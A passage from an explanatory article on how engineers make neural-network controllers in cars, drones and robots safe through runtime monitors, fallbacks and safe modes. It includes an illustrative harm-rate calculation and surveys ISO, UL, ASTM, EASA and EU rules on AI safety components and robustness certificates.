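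If the monitor is a second network that must meet level D, engineers have to show that it does, which is the proof they were trying to avoid. Using two copies of the same network is worse, because they make the same mistakes.

Shared inputs undermine the argument even if the monitor is simple. A fully tested program that compares the car's position with the lane lines will approve a wrong path if the network supplies those lines.

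The robustness check in Bosch's designs uses the same camera image and network as the function it monitors, and probably the same processor. It therefore cannot meet a high integrity requirement by itself. It can still reduce risk as an extra measure, for example by slowing the car early, while a separate limiter and an independent distance sensor meet the requirement.

### Hazards without a fault

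ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers dangers that arise even though nothing has broken. These can come from a gap in the specification, a limit of the system's performance, or misuse that the manufacturer should have expected. The pedestrian in dark clothes is such a case, because the camera, processor and software all work but the network doesn't perform well enough at night.

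Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a worn lane line, and then change the system, restrict where it may operate or hand control to a person. They must also search for hazardous situations they do not yet know about. A safe mode is one possible restriction, and a robustness check could detect some triggering conditions.

The standard also applies to the fallback, because a car may brake hard on an empty motorway when a check fails on a harmless shadow, even though nothing has broken. Rueß and Burton also note that emergency brakes can cause severe harm when they activate without reason. A manufacturer that lowers an alarm threshold to detect more errors therefore has to assess the additional false alarms as a hazard.

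ISO 21448 does not set a tolerable accident rate, so the manufacturer has to choose a criterion and justify it, for instance by comparison with human drivers. In the United States, road traffic kills roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. At an average speed of 30 mph, that is one death in about 2.8 million hours of driving.

### A rough calculation

The rate at which a car with a fallback causes harm is approximately

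harm rate = D · m + N · h.

D is the number of dangerous outputs per hour, and m is the share that the monitor misses or detects too late. N is the number of safe-mode entries per hour, and h is the chance that an entry causes harm. With invented values of 0.01 for D and m, 1 for N and 0.00001 for h, this gives

0.01 · 0.01 + 1 · 0.00001 = 0.00011.

The car would cause harm about once in 9,100 hours. Without a fallback, it would do so once in 100 hours, if every dangerous output causes harm. In the next table, one or two values change at a time.

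| Case | Harm from missed outputs, per hour | Harm from safe mode, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 |
| Monitor misses only 0.1% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Monitor misses only 0.1%, but the car enters safe mode 20 times an hour | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 0.00021 |
| One entry in 1,000 causes harm, for example because the car stops in a fast lane | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
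| Monitor warns in time of only 70% of dangerous outputs | 0.003 | 0.00001 | 0.003 |

Improving the monitor by lowering its threshold can thus make the car more dangerous overall. The 70% in the last row is close to what Liang and colleagues measured in the CARLA simulator, so assuming 99% is optimistic for a monitor of driving networks.

The average share m can also obscure a common cause of failure in the network and the monitor. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of dangerous outputs in good light but half of them in low sun, because it uses the same camera as the network. If half of all dangerous outputs occur in low sun, m is about 26% instead of 1%, and the harm rate rises to 0.0026 an hour, more than 20 times the original result.

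For ASIL D, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ safety-goal violations an hour from random hardware failures. The original result is 11,000 times as high, but the two numbers measure different things, because the target excludes errors made by a fully working network and a violated safety goal does not always injure anyone. The comparison still shows that hardware has to be far more reliable than any current monitor can make a neural network's outputs.

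Comparing the result with human drivers is more informative but requires knowing how severe the harm is. A car that causes harm once in 9,100 hours matches the American death rate only if fewer than one in 300 of these events is fatal.

Test driving by itself cannot confirm a rate of 10⁻⁸ harmful events per hour. Showing it with 95% confidence would take 300 million hours of driving without a harmful event, or 82 years for a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day. This is why standards call for arguments about the design as well as test results, and why independence between the network and the fallback is so important. If two elements fail independently, engineers can test each against a moderate failure rate and multiply the results.

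### Guidance written for AI

ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. ISO's contents list for the draft includes chapters on how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems and how that work fits into the safety engineering of the whole vehicle. Agreed measurements are still missing, and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* gives June 2026 as the start of a project to describe them.

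ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, gives non-binding guidance for machines of every kind. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. The report sorts uses of AI into levels by their effect on safety. The examples in the table apply these levels to the lane-following car.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
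|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network decides when to brake for an obstacle |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but makes no decisions, for instance because it only supports diagnosis | A network reports doubtful images to a separate program |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A network suggests test scenes |
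| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A network steers, and its errors determine how often a limiter has to act |
| D | No effect on the safety function, because the design keeps them apart | A voice assistant runs on its own computer |

A good fallback can therefore move the driving network from level A1 to level C. The monitor's level depends on its role. If the monitor is a second network that can put the car into safe mode without further checks, it arguably makes a safety decision and belongs in A1.

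A separate scale, from Class I to Class III, describes how well engineers can show that the AI has the required properties. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing. Nobody knew of suitable methods for Class III when TR 5469 came out, and Class III AI can be used only at level D. TR 5469 expects deep-learning models to fall into Class II or III. A fallback alone therefore does not make a network acceptable at level C, because engineers still need evidence about the network itself.

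TR 5469 favors building a system that tolerates failures over relying only on improving the AI. It describes two main designs: a monitor that switches to a simpler, non-AI backup, and a supervisor that keeps the AI's commands within safe limits. In the first design, the monitor must switch while the machine is still in the backup's recoverable set.

The guidance on limits offers less support for a fixed criticality limit. Tight limits can make the system behave like the limiter, which removes the benefit of using a network. Limits that depend only on the current input are usually unsuitable for a moving machine. A car, for example, keeps drifting after the steering command changes. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition instead suggests control barrier functions, which are used in safety filters.

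If the monitor uses AI, engineers have to justify its independence. The report suggests having different teams build the two networks, with different training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors. It leaves open whether any measure of diversity can identify which combination of networks will be most robust.

For testing, it recommends including rare but serious events more often than they occur in reality, in proportion to their risk. The results give an upper limit on the error rate with a stated confidence, but only if the test data resemble the conditions the machine operates in. Alarm thresholds set using data from summer journeys have the same weakness.

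ISO and IEC are preparing TS 22440 to succeed TR 5469. The first part will contain requirements, and its scope, as listed in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, explicitly covers non-AI safety functions that keep an AI system safe. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance. The third part gives examples, and comments on its committee draft closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Until the series is finished, manufacturers have TR 5469, which ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) listed as current in August 2026.

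### Safety cases and aircraft

UL 4600, an American standard for automated vehicles and similar products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each claim. It does not prescribe a particular fallback or a test with a pass mark. The third edition, from 2023, extended the standard to automated trucks.

The standard also calls for manufacturers to keep checking their claims after the product is in use. This suits a safe mode well because, if the safety case assumes one safe-mode entry an hour and the fleet records six, the manufacturer can learn that part of the argument is wrong before anyone is hurt. However, a persuasive safety case can rest on poor evidence, so the approach depends heavily on who reviews it.

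ASTM F3269 is the aviation standard for designs like the Simplex architecture. The 2021 edition covers aircraft functions that are too complex for conventional certification. The monitor, the switch and the backup must meet the assurance level that the hazard requires, which allows the complex function to meet a lower one.

This is the clearest match between a standard and the designs for AI controllers, but aircraft and cars differ in the information their monitors need. A small drone over open land can often fly a fixed route home or land where it is, and its monitor mainly needs position, height and speed. A car's monitor has to recognise people and vehicles, the task that required a neural network in the first place.

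EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, is addressing machine learning in stages. Its 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. The agency has left more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA's detailed guidance therefore does not yet cover an AI controller that flies an aircraft without human oversight.

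When engineers cannot fully explain or verify a network, the 2024 guidance suggests monitoring its output and falling back on a conventional system. This supports the idea of a safe mode but doesn't settle what may trigger one.

### European Union law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. The article lists redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", as one way to achieve robustness. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples. The article does not specify how large an input change a system must withstand or what a fallback must do.

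The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components in the water or electricity supply. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as a surgical robot.

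The amendments also changed the definition of a safety component, which now covers a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A monitor that triggers safe mode meets the first condition. The network that controls a robot has a different purpose, but its failure can endanger people, so it probably meets the second. According to the recitals, AI used solely for convenience or better performance does not fulfil a safety function. Manufacturers may try to rely on this, but the argument would be weak for a network that moves a heavy arm near people.

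Most of the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15, no longer apply directly to factory robots, because the amendments moved machinery to a different part of the Act. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that manufacturers should then need only one conformity assessment for the machine and its AI, though the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

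The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Under it, a fault in a control system's hardware or logic must not lead to a dangerous situation, and the system must withstand foreseeable malicious interference where the risk justifies it. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond their defined task and movement space. A limiter that keeps a robot arm inside a fixed area, regardless of the commands from its network, is a direct way to meet this last requirement.

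For up to a year and a half, therefore, the Machinery Regulation will apply but its new AI requirements may not. Manufacturers still have to meet the general safety requirements during that time. Until dedicated standards for AI in machinery exist, they can also use standards written for the AI Act, once the EU has officially listed them. AI that complies with those standards is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements.

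Cars were already in the part of the AI Act that now also covers machinery. Requirements for cars' safe modes still come mainly from vehicle approval rules, including the UN regulations. When the EU updates those rules, it must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. The 2026 amendments extended a similar duty to more articles of the EU's aviation law.

### Whether a robustness certificate is enough

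No standard or law described here is known to accept a robustness certificate as sufficient evidence of safety. TR 5469 comes closest to discussing such certificates. It lists formal guarantees that small changes do not alter a classification, alongside methods such as adversarial training, and notes that extending these guarantees to large networks remains a challenge. It also mentions randomized smoothing.

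ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to assess a neural network's robustness with formal methods. Engineers can use it to state and check a robustness property, but it does not set a certified radius at which a car or robot becomes safe. A general standard could not easily set one, because the useful radius depends on the camera, the task and how the machine uses the output.

Zheng and colleagues argue that even a formally verified property of a model is useful only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system. They recommend writing down the assumptions about each component's inputs and the guarantees about its outputs. For the lane-following car, a certificate could support the guarantee that the lane labels stay the same if sensor noise changes the image by less than 0.14.

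To turn this into a safety claim, the manufacturer would need evidence that the certificate does not provide. It would have to show that sensor noise on the road stays below 0.14, which is doubtful given the noise example with a length of 1.5. It would also have to show that the labels are correct, that the steering software turns them into a safe command, and that the car can stop safely when the certificate is missing.
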